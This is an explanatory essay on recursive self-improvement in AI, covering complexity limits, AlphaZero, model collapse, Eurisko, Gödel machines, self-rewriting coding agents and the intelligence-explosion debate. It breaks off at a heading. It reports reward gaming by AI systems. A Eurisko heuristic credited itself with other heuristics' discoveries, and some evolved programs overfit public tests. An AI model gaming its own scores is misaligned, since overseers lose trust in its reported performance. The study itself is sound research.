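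Three months later, Mahoney posted a draft paper that included a self-improving program he called "rather trivial". In his formal model, as Yampolskiy summarises it in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a goal is a function that gives each possible output a score. In *A model of RSI*, Denis (2008), another member of the list, objected that a program that rewrites itself is doing nothing special, because code and data are both contents of memory. A program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle keeps a changing list of pending moves, and an observer could call that list a program that rewrites itself. Mahoney agreed. Under his definitions, a self-improving program was no different from any program whose output would score higher if it had more time, such as a chess program that searches further ahead when given more time.

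Some contributors went further and assumed that a machine can't output a machine more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc's counterexample, which McCabe (2008) quotes in *Is there a model for RSI?*, is a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number each time. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, so some descendant must be more complex. This fits the log t limit, since the millionth copy needs about 20 bits for its model number. But a larger model number doesn't obviously make a machine better.

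John von Neumann raised an older version of the worry. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) credits him with the phrase "complexity barrier" and says his work on self-replicating machines grew out of the search for a way across it. In a passage quoted in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), von Neumann proposed a critical size. Machines below it can only build simpler machines, while each machine above it can build others that are more complex and have more potential. He can't have meant Kolmogorov complexity, because the log t limit on it applies at every size.

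AI researchers call the belief that a program could improve itself without limit the bootstrap fallacy, because decades of programs had learned for a while and then stalled. Hall thinks they generalised from systems that were too weak. By the same reasoning, he argues, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. His best counterexample is the scientific community, which seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn, though every individual scientist does. But scientists run experiments, and organisms live or die in a real environment. Hall's examples show that a system in contact with the world need not stall, but they don't answer the argument about sealed programs.

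### Does a better program have to be more complex?

Yampolskiy says the fundamental open problem of the field is whether a system can intentionally invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". The log t limit matters to self-improvement only if a more capable system must also be more complex, as Yampolskiy assumes.

Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that a program's Kolmogorov complexity does not limit what it can learn. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, the whole history of the universe has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 500 bits, including every animal, library and machine in it. The Earth alone is far more complex by this measure, because describing it requires specifying where in the universe it is. The quickest way to make a program more complex is to change a few million of its bits at random, which would probably break it.

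A theorem shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program up to a given length, whether it eventually stops, unless its own complexity is at least about that length. Shane Legg proved a similar result in 2006 for programs that learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity. These theorems set a minimum complexity, but reaching it doesn't guarantee the ability. Yudkowsky points out that swallowing "a bucket of random bits" would also raise your complexity. He accepts that a sealed mind could never solve the hardest problems of this kind, but doubts that seeing the stars would help.

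Replacing a lookup table with a rule usually makes a program shorter. A program that stores the 590,000-bit table for 8-bit sums, then replaces it with a loop that carries digits, becomes shorter and can add more numbers. The log t limit is an upper limit, so it doesn't prevent this. Bad programs can also be very complex, because a full description has to include every peculiar mistake they make.

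Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. The axioms of arithmetic determine whether a given 400-digit number is prime, but someone who has just read the axioms doesn't know the answer. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give an example that puts numbers on the difference. A list has n places, one of which holds a 1, and a program has had time to inspect b of them. On average it has learned

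log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits

about where the 1 is. With 1,024 places, that is 0 bits at the start, 5.5 bits after 512 inspections and 10 bits at the end. The data never changed, and the program never exceeded the 10 bits they contained. It simply had access to more of them.

The argument still holds for facts. A sealed program can work out the consequences of what it has, but it can't find out how a coin landed, what someone's telephone number is, or which city is the capital of a country it has never read about.

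### AlphaZero's 44 million games

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, comes close to being a sealed program that taught itself. It started with the rules of chess and no human games. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules fit into a few hundred bytes and that a short program can train the network, which ends up with tens of millions of parameters.

The network reads a position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeats a loop:

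1. **Search.** From the current position, the program explores 800 continuations. The network's probabilities decide which moves it tries first, and its estimates decide which ones it keeps returning to.
2. **Play.** The program picks a move, favouring those it explored most, and carries on until the rules end the game with a result z.
3. **Train.** For every position, the training program adjusts the network so that its probabilities p match the shares π of the search that each move received, and so that v matches z.

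Apart from a penalty on large parameters, the loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over the legal moves. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move wins a rook and spends 560 of its 800 continuations on it. The target for that move becomes 70%. Next time, the network will suggest the knight move sooner, so the search can spend its 800 continuations on looking further ahead. Samuel's checkers program learned in a similar way, but AlphaZero's network also learned its own features.

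David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that the chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 155 and losing six.

A lookup table can't explain this. Even at one byte per position, a table of the 10^43 chess positions Shannon estimated would be about 10^23 times the size of the 76-exabyte one for addition. The network trained on about 2.9 billion positions (700,000 batches of 4,096) and could not have memorised even those. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in language models. At that rate, the network's 50 million parameters could hold about 180 million bits, or one bit for every 16 training positions.

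AlphaZero learned almost nothing by Kolmogorov's measure. If its random choices come from a generator with a short seed, then the rules, the training code, the seed and the number of games completely describe the final network. Going from one game to 44 million adds only about 25 bits to that description, yet it turns a near-random player into a superhuman one, so the measure can't be capturing what improved.

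Like the advice in Michie's theory, AlphaZero's network stores the results of a long computation in a form the program can use in a fraction of a second.

### Measuring what a limited learner can find

Finzi and colleagues wanted a measure that would count what AlphaZero learned. Their *epiplexity* starts from the two-part code of the minimum description length principle but limits the time. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the program P that minimises

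length of P + average bits needed to encode the data with P.

The length of the best program is called the epiplexity, and it measures how much structure a learner can find in the time allowed. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures how much still looks random to that learner.

The string 010101… has little entropy and little epiplexity, while coin flips have a lot of entropy but almost no epiplexity. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, but Finzi and colleagues prove that for any learner limited to polynomial time it has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity, as coin flips do. A deterministic computation has therefore produced output that is random for every practical purpose.

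Nobody can search all programs, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest method records the loss on each new piece of data before the network trains on it, and adds up how far each value lies above the final loss:

epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss at the time − loss under the final network).

On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is a million bits. Random data give no area because the loss never falls, and a trivial pattern gives little because the loss falls at once. This method isn't rigorous. Its estimates are typically several times higher than those from the teacher-and-student method that Qiu and colleagues used to describe models, though the two methods ranked datasets similarly in the tests.

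Finzi and colleagues tested whether computation can create structure using cellular automata, which are rows of 0s and 1s updated by a fixed rule. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so each rule is a lookup table with eight one-bit entries, and there are 256 possible rules. They ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first.

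| Rule | What happened to the loss | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | fell quickly, then levelled off | low | low |
| 30 | made no progress | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | kept falling slowly | medium | high |

All three rules are eight bits long and ran for the same number of steps. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network that can't simulate every step can still learn how those patterns behave.

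A follow-up experiment used 64 steps of rule 54. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they trained with more of it. Past a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped. These networks had probably found the short rule and now had enough computing power to run it. A learner without enough time to run the short rule may need a longer program full of shortcuts.

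A network can also learn a method that the program behind its data never used. In one experiment, a generator produced sequences of eight symbols by looking up the probability of each next symbol in a table. The network received the table with some entries removed, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it had to use the remaining entries and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far, which the generator never did. The network reached the loss expected from combining lookup and estimation.

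Finzi and colleagues point out that the amount of structure doesn't determine how useful it is. In one test, they trained networks on chess games with the final board written either before or after the moves. Putting the board first made the task harder and epiplexity higher. After further training, these networks were better than the others at judging which side was ahead but no better at chess puzzles. The theory is also much weaker than the measurements. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues could prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. The evidence for anything larger comes from the estimates made in training.

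### Are language models missing a step?

Zenil and colleagues are more pessimistic about language models. They argue that predicting the next token only teaches a model to match the distribution of its training text. They think a system that improves itself would also have to build explicit models, such as programs, equations or causal diagrams, and test what follows from them.

One experiment compared program search with training a small transformer on 48 hidden rules that generate strings of bits. Each method saw 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. The transformer, trained on the 16 bits, got 54% right, barely better than guessing. A program that searched 11,250 candidate rules, kept those that fitted the 16 bits and averaged their predictions got 75%. The best search method identified 37.5% of the rules exactly, while the transformer identified none. The searches improved as they considered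 longer programs, without any new data. However, the candidates always included the right rule, so the searches started with a strong inductive bias, while the transformer had only random initial parameters and the 16 bits.

They also tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Solomonoff's mixture of all programs can never do much worse than any predictor it includes. If the mixture gives a weight of 10% to a simple counter, which predicts from how often each symbol has appeared, the mixture's total loss can exceed the counter's by at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits on any sequence. On their worst sequences of 24 digits, the language models' losses exceeded the counter's by 4.5 to 128 bits, with a median of 36.5. That is good evidence that they don't predict like this mixture. But a mixture that gives the counter less weight could trail it by more, and over 256 digits the gap for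 three of the models settled at about 7 to 13 bits. The test also has little bearing on whether a model can improve itself.

The disagreement with Finzi and colleagues is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Zenil and colleagues accept that more computation can uncover structure in the same data, and that a neural network could learn to build and test explicit models. They think recent systems such as Fable and Astra are no longer purely statistical and are therefore better candidates for self-improvement. They mainly argue that generating more text doesn't by itself give a model any direction in which to improve.

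### Training on one's own output

A short calculation supports this point. Suppose a model produces texts with probabilities Q, and a successor with probabilities R trains on those texts. The successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the texts and D(Q‖R) is the number of extra bits it costs to predict them with R instead of Q. Training can't change H(Q), and D(Q‖R) is never negative and reaches zero only when R = Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy.

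Real successors train on a finite sample, which makes them worse than a copy. If a word is one in every thousand the model produces, a sample of a thousand words will miss it 37% of the time. A successor that reproduces the sample's frequencies will then never use the word, and neither will any later generation. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two random draws differ. With N draws per generation, the expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation, so with a thousand draws it halves in about 700 generations.

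Something similar happens to neural networks, though they don't copy frequencies this literally. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

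Another group, led by Matthias Gerstgrasser, showed the same year that the outcome depends largely on whether new text replaces the old or is added to it. In a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each one trains only on the latest output. If the output accumulates alongside the original data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times its initial value.

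The share of real data can even shrink towards zero and the error will still disappear, provided the share shrinks slowly enough. In a model without sampling noise, Zenil and colleagues mix a share α of the true distribution into each generation, which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the error is left after 99 rounds, and it keeps falling towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

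### What an outside check adds

AlphaZero also trained entirely on its own output and got much better, but in its case the rules of chess determined who won each game, regardless of the network's predictions. A proof checker provides the same kind of independent check for a program that writes proofs, and a clock provides one for a program that tries to make code run faster.

The self-imitation calculation shows why this changes the result. Suppose 10% of a model's proofs are correct and a checker discards the rest. The successor then trains on Q restricted to correct proofs, so at best it copies that distribution and produces only correct proofs. The restricted distribution is log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits away from Q, all in the direction of correct proofs. If no proof passes, the successor has nothing to train on. SOAR avoided this problem by learning from relabelled failures, with the Python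 interpreter as the checker.

Zenil and colleagues compared training with and without outside answers. A program started with eight bits from a hidden rule and added one bit in each of 14 rounds.

| Where each new bit came from | Accuracy on later bits | Rules identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own best guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true rule, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
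| The true rule, at the position the program was least sure of | 100% | 100% |

All three versions agreed perfectly with the bits they had accepted, so a program that measured only its own consistency could not have detected that it was failing. Choosing the questions also cut the average time to identify the rule from about seven rounds to five. But the two successful versions received true bits that they could not have computed from the first eight, so the experiment shows the value of new data more than the value of a check that only accepts or rejects.

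A proof checker supplies no new data in this sense. It is a short program, and the axioms already determine whether each proof is valid, so adding it to a sealed system hardly changes the system's Kolmogorov complexity. The check can run on the same computer, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero, as long as training can't alter its results. In Samuel's checkers program, the fixed weight on piece advantage served as this check.

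Zenil and colleagues think the hard case is when the check itself has to improve. The rules of chess are complete, but a program that studies an unfamiliar physical process has to decide what to measure and which experiment would distinguish two explanations. If it also revises its own standard of success, it may choose one that is easier to meet. Experiments can still prove the program wrong, and they give it facts about the world that it could not have calculated.

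## What have programs that rewrite their own code achieved?

AlphaZero's network changed over 44 million games, but the program that trained it stayed the same. A self-modifying program can rewrite its training program too. Michie's memo functions changed only a program's stored answers, and Samuel's checkers program changed a rule by adjusting its weights. Both got better at their tasks without getting better at learning. Only a change to the method of finding rules can alter how fast a program learns. DreamCoder's library changed that method to some extent, because each new function made later programs easier to find.

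*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar scale, taken from Yampolskiy. At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without necessarily improving, as some computer viruses do. At the next, it improves within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. At the highest, it improves its ability to improve. According to the paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the highest level, though people have been trying since the 1970s.

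### Eurisko's heuristics about heuristics

AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the mid-1970s, explored mathematics with about 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to take an interesting function of two inputs and make both inputs the same, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. AM started with sets and reached numbers and primes, then found little more of interest. It could not change its heuristics, which worked better for sets than for the ideas it had reached.

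Lenat designed Eurisko, AM's successor, so that heuristics could modify other heuristics. *Cognitive Economy* (Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr, 1979) advises programmers to keep whatever a program will modify as separate, clean and explicit as possible. Eurisko therefore stored each heuristic as a record with many small fields for its conditions, actions and past results. Changing one field often produced another sensible heuristic, whereas a random change to a long block of code usually produced nonsense. Each heuristic also had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery.

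In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the space war game Traveller, and it won again the next year under changed rules. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had regularly reviewed its ideas and discarded the bad ones, and he credited himself with about 60% of the win.

A heuristic that Eurisko wrote soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers after other heuristics made valuable discoveries. Eurisko could make the same kind of edit to any safeguard written as ordinary Eurisko code, so Lenat added a small part that the program could not change.

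Eurisko stalled for much the same reason as AM. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM had done well because short programs in Lisp, the language it was written in, correspond closely to simple mathematical functions, so small edits to the code often produced meaningful mathematics. Lenat had provided that correspondence by choosing Lisp, and the program could not create a similar one for each new subject. Eurisko's fields restored the correspondence for heuristics, but people had designed the fields too. Lenat concluded that such programs lacked everyday knowledge and spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand.

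### When each new rule costs time

Like Michie, Lenat and colleagues recommended that programs store results rather than work them out again. They assumed storage was cheap and computing time scarce, but finding the right stored result also takes time.

Steven Minton, then at Carnegie Mellon University, measured this cost in the late 1980s and called it the utility problem. His planning program, PRODIGY, analysed why a choice had worked or failed and turned the explanation into a rule for similar choices. It then had to check the conditions of every such rule at each decision. Minton defined a rule's utility as

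utility = (average saving when it applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it.

Suppose a program spends 100 milliseconds searching at each decision, and checking a rule takes 1 millisecond. A common rule applies at one decision in 50 and then saves 200 milliseconds, so it saves 4 milliseconds per decision on average and has a utility of 3. A rare rule saves just as much when it applies, but that is only at one decision in 1,000. It saves 0.2 milliseconds on average, so its utility is −0.8. If the savings simply add up, the program's times are:

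| Rules learned | Searching | Checking rules | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 ms | 0 ms | 100 ms |
| 10 common | 60 ms | 10 ms | 70 ms |
| 10 common and 100 rare | 40 ms | 110 ms | 150 ms |

Although every rule is correct and reduces the search, the program is slower after the 38th rare rule than before it learned anything. Minton's program estimated the utility of its rules and discarded those that took more time to check than they saved. In the 1990s Robert Doorenbos, also at Carnegie Mellon, found ways to share the checking between rules, which let programs learn more than 100,000 rules without slowing down much. A collection of narrow rules still grows with the number of cases, like a lookup table. Rules that each cover many cases score higher under Minton's formula.

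### The Gödel machine

A program that edits itself may damage the part that does the editing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, avoids this by changing its code only after proving that the change will help.

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a machine that starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for code that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof that running this code now would bring more expected reward than leaving the machine as it is. The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, its goal and whatever is known about its surroundings. When the search succeeds, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any of the machine's code, including the program that searches for proofs.

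If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. A rewrite therefore has to be better than waiting, and Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available in this sense, given its axioms and resources.

Some improvements are easy to prove. If the machine adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, a short proof by induction shows that n(n + 1)/2 gives the same result. For n = 1,000,000, three operations replace about a million. Proving that a new learning method is better is much harder, because its success depends on inputs the machine hasn't yet received. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method is better on average over all possible problems, so the axioms would have to rule out most of those problems. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, or whose proof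 would take more time or space than it has.

Searching for a proof is also a problem. If a proof can continue in ten ways at each line, there are 10^50 candidates with 50 lines. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that write proofs, rather than listing the proofs directly. This helps only if the proof has a pattern that a short program can produce.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests to a programming system. Nobody can prove that this seemingly helpful change will be useful, because its effect depends on how the language model inside the system was trained. Their system and similar ones therefore try each change and measure the result. Such measurements are much easier to obtain than proofs, but they cover only the tasks someone chose. Lenat and colleagues had already noted that past experience can be expected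 to help a program in future only if its surroundings don't change too much.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver asks the language model GPT-4 for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is code too, so they had it improve itself. Its own score was the average quality of the solutions it then produced for a test task. If Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, û this average score and L the language model, then

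Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

GPT-4, the test task and the scoring stayed the same throughout. The task was to learn the parity of an unknown subset of ten bits when a few of the training answers were wrong. The original improver's solutions averaged 61% accuracy, and accuracy on new instances rose over the first three rounds. Many of the rewritten improvers used standard search methods, such as working from several good versions at once or accepting worse versions early on to avoid getting stuck.

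During this process, GPT-4 saw only a template with blanks where the task would go, so the improver could not simply acquire a solution to the parity task. Zelikman and colleagues then took one rewritten improver and used it unchanged on five other tasks:

| Task | Starting solution | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to places | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
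| Satisfying logical conditions (3SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without errors | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improvement carried over to all five, though it was tiny for one. The last row also shows the limits of the better search, which raised the average but did not reliably find the rule, even though Gaussian elimination completely solves parity when the data has no errors.

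The same procedure usually failed with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Only 3 of 25 runs improved the score by 3% or more, and on average the improver got worse. The method could only make better use of the programming ability a model already had.

Scoring errors were another hazard. An early version of the parity score did not check the shape of the list of predictions, so a program that returned the wrong shape received an "accuracy" of over 1,000%.

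### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues applies the idea to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit software files and run commands. The agent rewrites the Python code around its language model, including its tools, instructions and the order of its steps.

In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and puts it in the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would not have produced that agent.

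The language model, the test tasks, the archive and the way of choosing parents all stayed fixed. The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. In a comparison where the original agent wrote all the changes, the score improved at first but soon levelled off. This suggests that the agents had become better at both modifying code and solving the tasks.

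The changes were the kind a human engineer might make. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage of text, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose among them. Most of them worked elsewhere too:

| What changed | Original agent | Rewritten agent |
|---|---|---|
| From SWE-bench to Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| From Polyglot to SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
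| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The agent that had practised on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the one that had practised on Polyglot, but transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing a single file from scratch, so an agent practising on them may have little need to develop tools for navigating a large project.

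### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and a database supplies good versions for further changes. The user writes the evaluator, and neither the evaluator nor the models change during a run. AlphaEvolve is only a partial example of a program that rewrites its own code because, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out, it improves programs for particular tasks rather than the agent that writes them.

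However, some of the programs were part of the system that produces Gemini. AlphaEvolve sped up one step in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. A step that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this step must have accounted for only about 5% of the total, which is the most that any further speedup of it could have saved. Another program, which assigns jobs to Google's computers, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips.

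AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. The same fixed-length instructions also work for larger matrices, because each entry can itself be a matrix. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, applying the method at five levels takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, almost 10% fewer.

Whether AlphaEvolve finds a rule depends partly on what the user asks for. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems in two ways. In "search mode", it writes programs that look for the best answer for one size, such as a packing of 11 objects, which gives a single very good table entry. In "generalizer mode", it must write a program that works for any size, and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes. Georgiev and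 colleagues found generalizer mode harder, but it led to some of their most interesting results. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it works, including for sizes that nobody tested, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

People still have to say what counts as a good answer. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem. In other scientific uses, however, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding goals and constraints that led to valid solutions.

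### Rewriting the method of improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent followed a fixed procedure to analyse its failures and decide what to change. People had written this procedure for coding tasks, which limited the system outside programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure part of the code that the program can rewrite. Each "hyperagent" has one part that does the task and another that modifies both parts.

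Researchers ran the system on two tasks together, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from zero to 71%. Much of that gain is less impressive than it looks, because the original agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guessing would be right half the time. The robot result is better evidence of a general skill. The system had practised designing rewards for walking forward. When tested on making the robot raise its body as high as possible, it almost always designed rewards that made the robot jump.

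To test the improvement procedure directly, the researchers moved hyperagents from these two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and let them write new versions for 50 rounds with the procedure frozen. The best versions reached a median accuracy of 63%. Agents from a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the earlier tasks stayed at zero. Transferring only the part that makes modifications produced a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 for transferring only the part that does the task. The successful hyperagents had added a record of past scores and a memory for notes about which changes had worked and why.

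This is a change to the method of finding rules. It sped up learning on a new subject, but the advantage was mostly a head start. When the researchers let the procedure keep changing for 200 rounds, transferred hyperagents reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents stayed fixed.

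Other successors have concentrated on programming. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by all its descendants, since a mediocre agent may still lead to good ones. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that agents developed on Polyglot also improved on two versions of SWE-bench without further changes. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) report the highest scores in a comparison in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. On SWE-bench Pro, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%. Their own system, ELITE, went from 60.0% to 85.6% without running its new versions on any test tasks while it was improving.

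### Better methods or a closer fit to the test?

A self-modifying program can raise its score by finding a better way to work or by picking up details that help only on the test tasks. The second is a form of memorising, even if the program never stores an answer, because the details come from those tasks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used to choose among agents but 30.7% on the full set. Chance alone typically moves a score on 50 tasks by six or seven points, so the top scorer among dozens of agents was probably lucky. The original agent scored 14% on both sets, so roughly two-thirds of the apparent gain remained on the full set.

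Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined four systems that work like AlphaEvolve in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* Over 121 runs, the most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same program's ancestry. The researchers also took 15 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, using 24 trials each. For 13 of the programs, this matched or beat the best result of the whole run, so the later rounds had mostly been finding good settings for one problem.

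On programming contests, two of the four systems tested did worse on hidden tests for at least 30% of the problems, despite improving on the public ones. This matters less when AlphaEvolve looks for a single mathematical object, because an exact check of that object is enough, whereas a contest program has to work on inputs it hasn't seen. For example, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how the system rewrote a program that searches for a bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. The researchers then verified the resulting bound separately in exact arithmetic.

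ELITE provides the best evidence that most of the coding agents' gain did not come from fitting the test. It could not select versions for their test scores, yet it gained 25.6 points, compared with 28.3 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. If fitting the test had produced most of the improvement, the difference should have been far larger. The edits that also helped a newer Claude model on SWE-bench can't have depended on quirks of the older model.

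These general improvements are still fairly ordinary. Some, such as trying a problem several times, also use more computation, which raises scores without any better rule. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that much of the gain from systems that modify their own tools and instructions comes from better engineering, not recursion. They also cite a test in which reusable procedures written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points, while procedures written by language models gave no measurable gain. Self-modifying programs have found better ways to use a language model, and some of these work on new tasks, but the model itself, which supplies most of the ability, stayed the same in all these experiments.

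## Could self-modifying learners bring rapid gains in capability?

A program that could design and train its own language model, as well as rewrite the code around it, would be closer to the "ultraintelligent machine" that the mathematician I. J. Good imagined in 1965. Such a machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that this would include designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

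*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this argument relies on repetition, with each machine designing another that is better at design than itself. But repetition alone doesn't produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the next gains 50 points, and every later gain is half the previous one. The scores run 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, always rising but never reaching 200.

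How fast the gains shrink depends partly on whether the machines improve by collecting answers or by finding rules. Suppose AI research involves a million kinds of problem, and the hundredth most common kind turns up a hundredth as often as the most common, the thousandth a thousandth as often, and so on. A program that learns by filling in a table can start with the most common kinds. With 1,000 entries, it can handle about 52% of the problems it meets. With 2,000 it can handle 57%, and with 4,000, 62%. Each doubling of the table adds only about five percentage points, even if every entry takes the same effort to add. A single rule that covered all million kinds would let the program handle every problem, and the next machine could use the same rule.

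### A stock of knowledge or a few good methods?

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008. Hanson thought a mind's ability comes mostly from a large stock of particular knowledge, which takes a long time to build. He agreed with the lesson Lenat had drawn from Eurisko before starting Cyc, which he summed up in *I Heart CYC* as "AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little". If that is right, a clever new method would give its inventor only a small lead, because most of the work is gathering knowledge. AI projects would also tend to advance together, since they can copy or buy knowledge from one another.

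Yudkowsky thought a few general methods matter most. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, so fairly small differences in design must have been enough to let humans build rockets. He also thought a program that could rewrite its own methods would be something new. Scientists have improved their tools and knowledge for centuries with the same kind of brain, whereas an AI could build its discoveries about thinking directly into the system that makes the next discovery. When a process feeds back into itself like this, Yudkowsky wrote, "it should either flatline or blow up". A gradual rise would require diminishing returns of just the right strength.

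Hanson answered that almost any development can look unprecedented or familiar, depending on how abstractly one describes it. He said growth had opened new channels for growth before, and asked why this case was so different. Another participant, Phil Goetz, argued that knowledge builds on itself only when it spreads to new subjects. He said steady progress on a single subject, such as faster chips or a cure for cancer, takes exponentially more resources, and that the same would be true for an AI that keeps studying how to improve itself. Yudkowsky replied that the historical record nearly rules out diminishing returns that severe.

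The evidence since then is mixed. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, supported his side, because a simple general method had quickly surpassed all human knowledge of the game. Hanson thought that success at one board game is weak evidence of how much a broadly capable system needs to know. Language models don't fully fit either view. The code that trains them is short and general, as Yudkowsky would expect, but they are of little use until they have trained on a large part of what people have written, as Hanson would expect.

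### Chollet's objection

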